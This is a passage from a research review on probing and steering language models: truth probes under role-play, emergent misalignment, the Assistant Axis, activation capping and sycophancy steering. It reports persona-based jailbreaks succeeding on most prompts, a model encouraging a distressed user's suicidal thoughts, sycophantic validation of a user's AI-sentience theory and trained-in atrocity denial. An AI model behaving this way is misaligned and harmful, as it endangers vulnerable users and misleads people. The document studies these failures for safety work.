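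The same probes failed on a role-play test in which the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues counted false statements as honest in this test because the user had asked for them. A probe of literal truth should therefore have ranked nearly every pair backwards, with an AUROC close to 0, and a probe of what the user expected should have scored close to 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, so they apparently measured neither property cleanly.

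A probe's score also depends on which token it reads. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told Llama 3.1 8B to judge statements incorrectly, which cut its accuracy on simple ones from 97 to 10 percent. Probes at the last token before the reply could predict the model's answer, even when it was deliberately wrong. Long and colleagues suggest that the model keeps the fact and reverses the answer at a late stage. That may be right, but they trained a separate probe for each instruction, so the probes' success can't show that a single factual signal persists under all the instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a standard truth probe that read the last token of the statement did little better than chance on characters who contradict the facts. It did markedly better when it read the token that marks the end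 of the turn.

A probe's score may also reflect how committed the model is to an answer, rather than whether the answer is true. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answers were correct, then used the same probe when the user asked again. When the model repeated a wrong answer, the score rose on 79 of 80 questions. It shouldn't have risen if the probe measured truth, so the probe may be measuring commitment instead. The pattern didn't hold on new questions for four other models, though, so it may be limited to a few models.

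### Reversals during a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues first showed that their own probe had this kind of problem. Their main model was Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They trained the probe on yes-or-no questions with no preceding conversation, then put a short exchange before the questions, in which the user declares that it is opposite day and the model agrees that the Earth is larger than the Sun. By the end of the exchange, the probe scored false answers higher than true ones. It seems to detect something like "the answer that is called for", which is normally the true answer.

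They therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions, labelling the answers by the facts in both cases. Only a direction that is unaffected by the game can separate true from false answers in both sets. This removes the most obvious confusion, between what is true and what counts as correct in the game, though other roles might still affect the direction.

They summarised the probe's results with a margin:

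margin = Σ [ φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻) ]

Here φ is the probe's score, q is a question, a⁺ is its factual answer and a⁻ is its non-factual answer. The sum runs over all the questions. Suppose there are two questions. Before a conversation, the factual answers score 3 and 1 and the non-factual answers score −2 and −1, so the margin is 5 + 2 = 7. Afterwards, the factual answers score −1 and 0 and the non-factual answers score 2 and 1, so the margin is −3 − 1 = −4. A negative margin means that, on balance, the probe scores non-factual answers higher than factual ones. Lowering every score by the same amount leaves the margin unchanged, which is useful because one of the conversations pushed all the scores toward "non-factual".

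The researchers replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. In both cases, the margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions on the conversation's topic. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way. After the chakras conversation, its accuracy fell from 78 percent to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99 to 95 percent on general facts. The chakras conversation is the stronger evidence, because people disagree about what a model should say about its own consciousness.

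A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness had much the same effect as a replayed one. Gemma 3 12B showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4B version showed little change. Larger models may therefore be more prone to these reversals, although Lampinen and colleagues note that the smallest model may just use its context poorly.

Two further experiments suggest that the change follows the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claims to be conscious and the other denies it. The margin swung back and forth as Gemma processed each side, which is hard to explain as a lasting change in what the model represents as true. In the other experiment, the researchers added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user says that the conversation was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The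 margin for chakra questions moved substantially, but not fully, back toward the facts. The margin for general facts unexpectedly shrank, although accuracy on them stayed at about 95 percent.

Stories clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues had the user request a science-fiction story and the model write it. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun hardly changed the margin for questions about its subject. A story about a conscious language model, also named Gemma, changed it somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did. So false claims in the model's own turn aren't enough to cause a reversal. Apparently the model, rather than a narrator, has to make them.

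### Fifteen historical characters

Sturgeon and colleagues chose characters whose mistakes are well documented. Ten are historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Alan Turing, and five are general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, the researchers generated 120 statements they call **era-believed**, which are false but which the character would probably have accepted. One of Darwin's is that the luminiferous aether transmits light. They also generated 120 **era-false** statements, which cover similar topics but which the character would have rejected. Since both kinds are false, a difference in how the model represents them can't be due to their actual truth.

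They tried five ways of changing the model, the last of which involves no historical character:

- A system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions, describes the character.
- Up to 32 biographical questions and answers come before the test without naming the character.
- Persona fine-tuning trains the model further on 300 replies in character.
- Open Character Training, a more thorough method, trains the model toward a written account of the character and then on self-descriptions in that role.
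- Training on bad medical advice produces emergent misalignment.

**Emergent misalignment** is broad misbehaviour that results from training on a narrow set of bad examples. After the medical training, Llama 3.3 70B gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 6 percent of the time, up from zero.

Training can shift a probe's scores in ways unrelated to truth, so Sturgeon and colleagues rescale each model's scores to put the average false statement at 0 and the average true statement at 1. The lift is the increase in a claim's calibrated score after training. Suppose that, before training, false statements average −2, true ones average 2, and the aether claim scores −1.6. Its calibrated score is 0.4/4 = 0.1. If the averages after training are −3 and 2 and the aether claim scores −2, its calibrated score is 1/5 = 0.2. The lift is +0.1, even though the raw score fell.

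They also tested whether the model would stand by a false claim. They put the claim in the model's previous turn, had the user reply that many experts disagree, and counted how often the model defended it. A second test asked a question whose answer depends on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it. The main results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Training | Lift | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
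|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The lifts in this table are not quite comparable. The first is for era-believed claims. The second comes from layer 30, and Sturgeon and colleagues elsewhere describe the same number as a difference between era-believed and era-false claims. At layer 56, that difference is +0.201. The third also comes from layer 56 and is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible.

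The 56 percent defence rate for emergent misalignment also covers more than those statements. It pools 13 categories, including ordinary facts about geography, where the lift was close to zero but the model still defended false claims at a high rate. Part of the 56 percent therefore probably reflects a general reluctance to back down. That reluctance doesn't fully explain the rate, since the same model defended true statements only 35 percent of the time.

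The comparison is fairer when both kinds of training use the same number of examples. With about 7,000 each, training Llama to play Ada Lovelace produced a lift of +0.17 and a defence rate of 3 percent, while training it on the medical advice produced +0.44 and 46 percent. With 4,000 examples, the order was the same for Llama, but both lifts were close to zero for Qwen 3 8B. Training another model on insecure code also raised the scores of claims denying atrocities, so the effect isn't specific to medicine.

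Surprisingly, training a model on bad medical advice changes its representation of history more than training it to be a historical character does. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character already available in the model, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes the model's worldview. The probes can't settle whether this is right, because the same scores could come from changing the stored values or from giving the model a new default character to which atrocity denial seems true.

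### The protection gap

Sturgeon and colleagues also report a subtler effect of role-play. Taking on a character lowered the probe's scores for most kinds of statement, including true ones, but it lowered them less for era-believed claims. They call the difference the **protection gap**:

protection gap = (change in era-believed score) − (change in era-false score)

At layer 30 of Llama, for example, the system prompt lowered the average raw score by 0.91 for the era's mistakes and by 1.88 for the comparison statements, a gap of 0.97. The gap arose because the scores for the era's mistakes fell less, not because the probe rated them as more true.

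At layer 56, the gap was +0.86 for the system prompt, +0.93 for persona fine-tuning, +0.46 for 32 biographical answers and +0.56 for Open Character Training. It was positive for at least 14 of the 15 characters under every method. This is good evidence that playing a character affects in some way how the model represents the character's opinions, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. On Llama at layer 30, biographical answers about the right person gave a gap of 0.88 and answers taken from the other characters gave 0.67, so about three quarters of the effect didn't depend on which person the model was supposed to be. On Qwen 3 8B, only the matching biography produced a positive gap.

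The size of the gap also depends on the probe and the scale of its scores. In the raw scores at layer 56, persona fine-tuning has the largest gap. But when Sturgeon and colleagues retrained the probe for each model and calibrated the scores, Open Character Training had a gap of +0.201 and persona fine-tuning had almost none. The results from layer 56 are safer to rely on than those from layers 24 to 30 of Llama, where a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on chat-formatted text.

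The behavioural tests support the view that persona fine-tuning is shallow. The fine-tuned models had a defence rate of 65 percent for true claims that the character would have accepted, compared with 14 percent for era-believed claims and 0.5 percent for era-false ones. They often retracted a mistake while staying in character, such as when playing Darwin and conceding the point about the aether. They also tended to defend claims with higher probe scores more often, about 27 percent of the time for claims one standard deviation above the average score and about 7 percent for claims one standard deviation below it.

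### Why one study finds reversals and the other doesn't

There are at least four differences between the designs that might explain the results:

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the probe reads | The word "Yes" or "No" | The last token of a statement | Indirect, from other experiments |
| Whose turn it reads | The model's | The user's | Reportedly little effect |
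| Topic | What the conversation was about | Errors of a character's era | Direct, from one of the two studies |
| Preceding text | A conversation | A description or short biographical answers | Direct for framing, but not for length |

The best-supported explanation is the topic. The conversations that reversed Gemma's representations of chakras did not reverse its representations of general science. Most of the claims that Sturgeon and colleagues tested are like the general science questions, in that the description of the role doesn't argue for them. Describing Darwin as a careful naturalist, for example, doesn't argue for the aether. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) provide related evidence in *How Context Shapes Truth*. They measured the angle between a model's truth directions with and without a passage of background text, and found a larger angle when the passage contradicted what the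 model had learned in training. Their passages involved no role-play. Tran reports that Sarkar and colleagues found that one model's assertion in a dialogue can shift another model's representation of whether the claim is true. Repeated assertion, rather than the role, may therefore explain some of the reversal in the chakras conversation.

The length of the context probably matters less than its type. Opposite day reversed the first, simpler probe within three short turns, while a full story about life inside the Sun had almost no effect on the improved one. But neither study varied only the length.

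Sturgeon and colleagues say that placing the statements in the model's own turn doesn't significantly change their results. This would be evidence against the second explanation, but the appendix they cite for this claim covers a different check. The two studies also used different models and scales, and nobody has tested how much of the disagreement comes from these differences.

Both studies may be right, because they probe the model at different positions. In the experiments with cups, the routers that select between belief and reality act at the last token of the question. Lampinen and colleagues probe after that point, at the answer, so their probe may partly measure which answer fits the selected frame. Sturgeon and colleagues probe at a statement that nobody has asked the model to assess, where there may be nothing to select. If so, Lampinen and colleagues detected changes of frame,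 while the stored content that Sturgeon and colleagues measured changed little.

This is conjecture, and the improved probe's training on opposite day counts against it. If all frames work alike, that training should have stopped the probe from tracking the answer that fits the frame. Researchers could test the conjecture directly by reading the probe at both positions in the same conversation. They could present the claims about chakras as plain statements in the user's turn after the conversation that reversed them. They could also ask a model playing Darwin whether the aether exists and read the probe at its answer.

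### Getting the facts back

A change of frame is reversible if the underlying representation survives. The evidence for reversibility is reasonably good when the role comes only from the text. The weights are unchanged, so a new conversation restores the original behaviour, and in the scripted argument, representations also switched back within a single conversation. The chakras conversation suggests that the return may be incomplete, at least after one corrective exchange.

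A model fine-tuned on a persona seems to keep most of the facts, judging by its small lift and its readiness to retract. But after Open Character Training, Llama denied facts discovered after the character's time 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. Asking such a model to answer from its own view might just return the character's mistake, because training has made that mistake part of the view. The same worry applies to emergent misalignment, where the probe found the larger lift without the model being told to play a role. In neither case has anyone tested whether changing the frame recovers the original facts.

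A second difficulty is that adding the same direction can work in one long conversation and have the opposite effect in another. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction, at the token before the answer, that separates questions whose correct answer is "yes" from those whose correct answer is "no". In an empty context, adding it made Gemma more likely to say "yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, adding it made "no" more likely. The consciousness conversation caused no such reversal. Their truth probe used a different direction, so the reversed steering effect doesn't show that the reversed margin caused Gemma's wrong answers.

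A fixed direction could lose its effect if the model's truth direction changes. Suppose a researcher adds α times an old direction v, and the model's truth direction is now u, with both directions of length one. The change along u is α cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. The intervention therefore has half its intended effect at 60 degrees, none at 90 degrees, and the opposite effect beyond that. Adarsh and colleagues found that adding background text always left some angle between the old and new directions, which were closest in the middle layers and nearly perpendicular in the early ones.

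Training can rotate the truth direction in a similar way. At layer 56 of Llama, Sturgeon and colleagues compared each trained model's truth direction with the original model's. The cosine similarity was 0.82 after persona fine-tuning, 0.58 after emergent misalignment and 0.40 after Open Character Training. If a vector's effect shrinks roughly in line with the cosine, a vector built on the original model would lose more than half its effect after Open Character Training.

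A direction that separates true from false statements well in every domain may still be a poor choice for steering. Ying and colleagues found such a direction in Llama 3.1 8B, but adding it made the model slightly worse at favouring correct answers over wrong ones. Most domain-specific directions helped a little, but the one for sycophancy did more harm than the general direction.

Some directions deteriorate less. *Don't Ask* (2026) reports on probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models. From the second turn to the tenth, the probes still separated high from low levels in all 32 combinations of model and property, and the separation was statistically significant in 31. For interest and impulsivity, the separation was somewhat smaller than on the first turn. These properties concern manner or mood rather than truth, so a steering vector for a character might deteriorate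 less over a conversation than one for factuality.

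## Steering the character: the Assistant Axis and role-play drift

A developer can try to control which character a model speaks as, rather than change its individual beliefs. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues did this by steering along the **Assistant Axis**, their measure of how assistant-like a model's current character is. They used three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

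### Building the axis

The researchers started with 275 characters, including a consultant, a gamer, an oracle and a ghost. The model answered the same 240 questions under each of five system prompts per character, giving 1,200 replies for each. The questions were meant to draw different answers from different characters. One asked how the model views people who take credit for others' work. The model also answered the questions 1,200 times as itself.

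The replies for each character became a **role vector** as follows:

1. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged whether each reply was fully in character, partly in character or not in character. A partly in-character reply still comes from an AI, but one with some of the character's attributes.
2. The researchers discarded the replies that were not in character, along with any remaining group of fewer than ten.
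3. They averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of the replies in each group.

A character could therefore have two role vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". The axis uses only the "fully" kind:

axis = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean of the role vectors)

This is the usual difference of means, here between the assistant and many other characters. A pirate differs from the assistant in many ways, but averaging pirates with lawyers, ghosts and others should remove much of what is peculiar to pirates.

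The direction also appears without this subtraction. Lu and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on all of each model's role vectors to find the directions along which they vary most. In every model, the main direction had fantastical characters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant lay within 3 percent of the end of the range on this direction, but well inside the range on the next nine. At the middle layer, the main direction had a cosine similarity of more than 0.71 with the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues still recommend the subtraction, because in Llama 3.1 70B the main direction didn't clearly pick out the assistant.

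Something like the axis seems to exist before a model is trained to be a chatbot. When the researchers added it to versions of Gemma and Llama without chat training, completions of "My job is to" described therapists and consultants more often and religious callings less often. This fits the suggestion by Marks and colleagues that assistant training selects among characters the model already has.

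### Steering in each direction

Lu and colleagues tested steering away from the assistant by giving the models roles such as lawyer or debugger and asking questions like "Who are you?" Without steering, the models typically answered that they were language models that could help with the job. With modest steering, they more often answered as the character. Qwen, given the role of an economist, answered that it was born in São Paulo. Gemma took on nonhuman identities more often than human ones, while Llama took on both about equally often. Stronger steering produced mystical, theatrical prose regardless of the role.

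To test steering toward the assistant, the researchers used persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that tell a model to play someone who would comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the models gave harmful replies to 65.3 to 88.5 percent of 1,100 such prompts, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent when asked the same questions without a persona. Steering toward the assistant significantly reduced the harmful replies. The models usually still answered but changed the advice. For example, Llama, playing an eco-extremist, recommended boycotts instead of vandalism.

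### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues also measured how the three models moved along the axis without steering. They had three other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their default character when helping with code, and mostly did so when helping with writing. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, regardless of which model played the user.

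The latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in a reply's position on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variance in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near its default. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its own experience, and requests for a particular literary voice moved it away from that default.

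A low position on the axis isn't harmful in itself. Lu and colleagues had Qwen answer a harmless question in a role, then asked it a harmful one. The position of the first reply correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful second replies. "Angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful replies more often. Distance from the assistant seems to indicate that the model's usual restraint is weaker, while the particular character determines much of how the model then responds.

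Fifteen turns may also be too few to conclude that coding is safe. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models on a long coding session, and one of its sessions had 1,242 turns. It found that drift was common but varied greatly between models. The average gap ranged from −0.15 to +0.83 points on a scale from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The score measures how assistant-like the wording is, so it doesn't show that the models moved along the Assistant Axis.

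Models can also drift from an assigned character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment in which two copies of Llama 2 70B talked to each other and drifted significantly from their assigned personalities within eight rounds. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), the average score on one persona stability scale fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over a conversation, or to 13.2 when the full character description was repeated at intervals. An instruction about specific behaviour, given only when drift crossed a threshold, worked best and slowed the decline by 87 percent. Repeating the description or prompting the model to reflect slowed it by 22 to 38 percent.

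But *ANIMASK* (2026), which had six models play characters in simulated stories, found that scores typically did not decline when the model had an explicit description of its character. Average scores for the character's knowledge, relationships and traits stayed between 87 and 96 out of 100. Without the description, the models at first inferred the character from the story, then moved away from it as the transcript grew. Drift from an assigned character is therefore not inevitable in long role-play, but the two studies differ in their models, tasks and scores, so it is hard to say why one found steep drift and the other found none when models had a description.

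### Activation capping

A constant push toward the assistant would counteract drift, but it would also act on replies that hadn't drifted. **Activation capping** intervenes only when the model's position on the axis falls below a chosen level. With v as the axis scaled to length one and τ as the level, it works as follows at each token:

1. Compute the projection v·h, which is the activation's position along the axis.
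2. If the projection is at least τ, leave the activation unchanged.
3. If it is lower, add just enough of v to bring it up to τ.

These steps fit into one formula:

h′ = h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

If v = (0.6, 0.8), τ = 4 and the activation is (1, 2), the projection is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, which is 1.8 below τ. The formula adds 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.08, 1.44), giving (2.08, 3.44), whose projection is 4. An activation of (4, 3) doesn't change, because its projection of 4.8 is already above τ.

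Despite its name, this kind of capping sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls the operation a floor and contrasts it with addition, which shifts every token equally. Suppose a reply has three tokens, and the constant push is just large enough to correct the lowest one:

| Projection before | After a floor of 4 | After adding 1.8 |
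|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| 2.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The floor changes one token, while the addition changes all three and pushes two of them further toward the assistant than necessary. At that layer, both methods change the activation only along the axis, although the change may have other effects in later layers.

The floor's advantage depends on τ. Lu and colleagues projected a large set of replies, mostly the ones they had used to build the role vectors, onto the axis and tried setting τ at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability, and was close to the default assistant's average position. Since the assistant lies near one end of the axis, this makes most sense if the percentiles are counted down from that end. Most of the role-play replies would then fall below the floor. So would many ordinary replies,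 though often only slightly, because the floor is near their average.

The intervention also had to cover several layers at once, and it worked best on layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. With these settings, harmful replies to the persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 percent. Overall performance didn't drop on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and it rose slightly with some settings.

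This is a good result, with two qualifications. The jailbreaks succeeded so often to begin with that a 60 percent cut would still leave harmful replies at around 26 to 35 percent, if the capped models' starting rates were within the range above. Lu and colleagues also chose the settings by comparing many of them on these same tests, which tends to overstate how well the chosen settings work.

Lu and colleagues also replayed four conversations with the cap on and the user's messages unchanged. In one, a user comes to think they are discovering a new theory of AI sentience, and mentions that their family is worried. Uncapped Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Capped Qwen hedged and nudged the user toward healthier behaviour. In another, where uncapped Llama had encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, capped Llama recognised serious distress and suggested contact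 with other people. They don't claim that these replies were the best possible, and four conversations are too few to establish how often the cap helps.

### English thresholds in other languages

All of these thresholds came from English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages, using translations of 30 of the characters and 50 of the questions. This smaller set reproduced the published English axis with a cosine similarity of 0.964.

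The axes for the other 30 languages had an average similarity of 0.743 to the English one, from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Noise explains little of this, since two separate English runs agreed at 0.969 and two Swahili runs at 0.886. Languages with more text on the web generally had axes closer to the English one:

| Share of web pages | Mean similarity to the English axis |
|---|---|
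| Over 1% | 0.846 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.777 |
| Under 0.1% | 0.577 |

Chinese was an exception. It has one of the larger shares, but its similarity was only 0.621.

To check the thresholds, Yoo and colleagues took Qwen's average activation when it answers as itself in each language, projected it onto the English axis, and subtracted the English floor at each of layers 46 to 53. The default character was above the floor only in English, and it tended to be further below the floor in languages with less text on the web. A cap with English thresholds would therefore act on a typical reply in the other 30 languages even when the model hadn't drifted. The floor would behave more like a constant push and lose much of its advantage.

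It is less clear how much harm this would do, because Yoo and colleagues measured positions and didn't test capped replies. They did test ordinary steering on persona-based jailbreaks in nine languages, where a strong push toward the assistant reduced the rate of clearly harmful help from 51 to 23 percent. An unintended push might therefore make the model safer in some languages, but it is unknown how much it would worsen ordinary replies.

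The English direction transfers to other languages better than the English thresholds do. When the researchers steered away from the assistant, using a language's own axis raised the harmful rate by only 2.1 percentage points more than using the English axis, averaged over nine languages. Swahili was one of the nine, even though a push along the English axis moves an activation only 0.378 times as far along the Swahili axis. With strong steering toward the assistant, the two axes did about equally well. A developer could perhaps keep the English direction and recalibrate τ for each language, which would take much less work than building 31 axes. GPT-5.6 Sol did the translations and nobody checked them, so the exact figures for individual languages are uncertain.

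### Steering as a prior, conversation as evidence

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) could explain why drift builds up. It treats a model as weighing hypotheses about which character it is playing. Steering changes the prior, the weight a character has before the conversation starts, and the conversation supplies evidence.

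They tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas, including a narcissist and a moral nihilist. The model had to say whether a given statement was something it would say. Before the question came up to 128 earlier exchanges with answers that fitted the persona, and the researchers also steered the model toward or away from the persona. Their equation for the log-odds of the persona is

log [ P(c) / P(c′) ] = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

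Here c is the persona and c′ is anything else. N is the number of earlier exchanges, and γ sets how much weight they carry. The steering strength is m, and a converts it into log-odds. The constant b is the starting point, which is negative for a persona the model wouldn't normally adopt. The α in the exponent makes each new exchange count for less than the one before, and is unrelated to the steering strength α in earlier formulas.

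The equation predicted the model's answers very well. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. The persona becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero, which happens at

N* = [ −(a·m + b) / γ ]^(1/(1−α))

The predicted and actual crossing points had a correlation of 0.97.

To apply this to drift, let c be some character other than the assistant. Suppose a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that the log-odds are m − 4 + √N. These numbers are invented, but they show the pattern:

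| Exchanges that fit the other character | Probability of that character, no steering | Probability with m = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 12% | 2% |
| 16 | 50% | 12% |
| 36 | 88% | 50% |
| 64 | 98% | 88% |

Drift builds up because evidence accumulates over the conversation. It can look sudden because the same change in log-odds moves the probability much more near 50 percent than near zero. Constant steering delays the point where the probability crosses 50 percent from 16 exchanges to 36, but doesn't prevent it. To keep the probability at its original 2 percent, the steering strength m would have to equal −√N, which is −4 after 16 exchanges and −8 after 64. Developers can't strengthen the steering indefinitely, because Bigelow and colleagues found that the equation breaks down when steering is too strong.

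On this account, a floor should do better. In their derivation, the log-odds depend on how far the activation lies along the character's direction, so limiting that position would also limit the log-odds, however long the conversation gets. This is an extrapolation, since they tested only addition and didn't use the Assistant Axis.

The account also fits some evidence from the replayed conversations. In one, the user told Qwen to play a broker of insider information. Later requests for ordinary explanations brought it back to its usual range on the axis, even without the cap, and half the time it then refused to help with a fake passport. Those requests would count as evidence for the assistant, just as reminders of an assigned character would count as evidence for that character.

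But a simple count of evidence gives the latest message no special weight, whereas Lu and colleagues found that this message predicts much of a reply's position on the Assistant Axis. Perhaps many conversations drift because the user's messages become steadily more emotional or strange, and the model mostly responds to each one as it comes. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by ending long and short conversations with the same message. If evidence accumulates, the reply should be further from the Assistant after the long conversation.

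### Character, tone or belief

The axis was built without varying whose belief a question was about, so a model could stay at the assistant end of the axis while agreeing that water is an element.

Kumar and Chopra (2026) come closest to testing this in *Authority Bias in Language Models*. They gave models a wrong answer, attributed either to a verified source or to a user who claimed expertise, and then removed various directions from the activations. On Qwen3.5-27B, removing a direction fitted to the user's endorsement lowered agreement with the wrong user by 41.6 percentage points. Removing an assistant axis, built much like that of Lu and colleagues, changed it by 0.4 points. Removing the axis also made little difference in GPT-OSS-20B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In OLMo-2-32B, however, it reduced agreement with the wrong source about as much as removing the source's own direction did.

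So in three of the four models, agreement with a mistaken user doesn't seem to depend on the Assistant Axis. This is evidence against treating the axis as a switch between the user's belief and the model's own. Capping could still affect agreement, because removing a direction sets the projection to zero, while capping raises it toward the assistant's usual level. The capped Qwen did stop endorsing the user's theory of AI sentience, an endorsement that Lu and colleagues describe as sycophantic. But that agreement arose after the model had drifted, so the cap may have worked by reversing the drift. Work on sycophancy has instead used the role vectors of particular characters, such as sceptics.

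The axis may also measure things other than character. The two sets of replies used to compute it differ in tone, vocabulary and whether the speaker claims to have had a childhood, as well as in who is speaking. Yoo and colleagues used a method that finds which words a direction makes a model more disposed to produce. At the assistant's end of the English axis, they found words like "recommendations" and "assistance". At the other end, they found Chinese words meaning "eternal", "forever" and "astonishing". This contrast looks at least as much like one between a report and a poem as one between two speakers. It might also explain why a model playing a debugger starts to sound mystical when it is steered strongly away from the assistant.

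*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that researchers could steer identity and manner separately. The team studied Gemma 3 4B with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Strengthening some features made the assistant take over from a character and comment on how it would play the part. Strengthening others gave the character the assistant's habits, such as repeatedly offering help, without changing its identity. The Assistant Axis probably combines both kinds of feature. The evidence is thin, because only eight features at an early layer, five at a middle layer and two at a later one brought out the assistant in any way.

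Danilov and colleagues also found features that switch the model between a detached assistant and an immersed performer. These sometimes became active when a user expressed strong emotion without asking for role-play, and the replies turned theatrical. This happened immediately in Gemma and gradually, over several turns, in Llama 3.1 8B. They connect this with drift along the Assistant Axis. If they are right, some of what the axis measures as a change of character may be a change in how dramatically the model writes.

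Capping is therefore hard to classify. It favours one frame, the default character, without adding a particular answer, so it is closer to a frame-level intervention than a push toward "compound" would be. But it also favours a calm and professional manner, as trait steering does, and it seems to have little control over whether the model reads the user's belief.

### Role-play the user wants

A novelist who asks for a bitter narrator wants the model to leave its default character, but the cap can't distinguish this from unwanted drift. Requests for a literary voice were among the messages that moved models furthest from the assistant, so they would probably trigger the cap often.

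Lu and colleagues do not report how well a capped model plays a character that the user legitimately wants. Their benchmarks don't cover it, and when they tested how readily models take on roles, they only steered away from the assistant. The nearest evidence is the insider-trading conversation, where capped Qwen still accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. That is about the best outcome one could hope for, but it is only one conversation, and it involves a character whose harmful advice nobody should want.

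Their examples of ordinary steering toward the assistant are less encouraging. When told to play a sadist, Gemma pointed out that it was an AI and recommended reputable sources on the subject. That reply is useless to someone writing a villain, though it would be sensible if the user wanted advice on hurting people. A floor might do less damage than the constant push used in this example, but if it is set near the assistant's average position, it could still remove much of what makes a character distinctive.

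Some useful roles are very unlike the assistant. For example, developers test chatbots with language models that play users, and these simulated users tend to be too patient and helpful. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) found that a role vector for "user" points away from assistant-like traits such as "helpful" and "explanatory". With steering toward this vector, simulated users ended the conversation 67 percent of the time, up from 48 percent, although strong steering made them leave too early and exaggerated their style. A cap on the Assistant Axis would presumably work against this kind of steering.

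*ANIMASK* suggests a way to measure how much the cap weakens role-play. It compared the decisions a model makes with and without a character description. The decisions differed about a quarter of the time, and in those cases the description determined the action 54 to 68 percent of the time for five of the six models. Repeating the comparison with the cap on would show whether the character still affects what the model does or only how it talks.

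Another possibility is to strengthen whichever character the user has chosen. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a direction that seems to do this. When the model had instructions to be evil, adding the direction raised its evilness score from 3.14 to 4.9. When the model was the ordinary assistant, the score stayed at 1.02, near the bottom of the scale, however strongly the researchers steered. So the direction doesn't make the model evil by itself, and it might help a model stay in a chosen role. But it also weakened the model's refusals. The evil character's compliance with harmful requests rose from zero to 95 percent, and even the default assistant complied with 45 percent under the same amount of steering.

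## Steering against sycophancy: trait vectors compared with role vectors

Researchers have tried two ways of steering a model that agrees with its users too readily. Trait steering pushes the model away from agreement. Role steering pushes it toward a character who is harder to persuade, such as a sceptic or a judge, which is closer to a change of frame. If that character brings its own standards for when to agree, role steering should still let the model agree with users when agreement is warranted. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods directly. Trait steering is older, and more is known about its side effects.

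### Contrastive Activation Addition

The standard trait method is **Contrastive Activation Addition**, or CAA, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, developed from the difference of means. For sycophancy, it starts with two-option questions in which a user describes themselves and gives an opinion. The researchers run the model twice on each question, once ending with the letter of the answer the user would like and once with the other letter. They record the residual stream at that letter and average the differences:

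v = (1/N) Σ [ a(p, c⁺) − a(p, c⁻) ]

Here p is a question, c⁺ is the sycophantic letter, c⁻ is the other letter, a is the activation, and the sum runs over N questions. The two runs differ only in the last letter, so the topic, length and wording cancel out. The letters cancel only if A is the sycophantic answer exactly half the time; otherwise v partly encodes "answer A". To reduce sycophancy, the researchers subtract v at every token of the reply.

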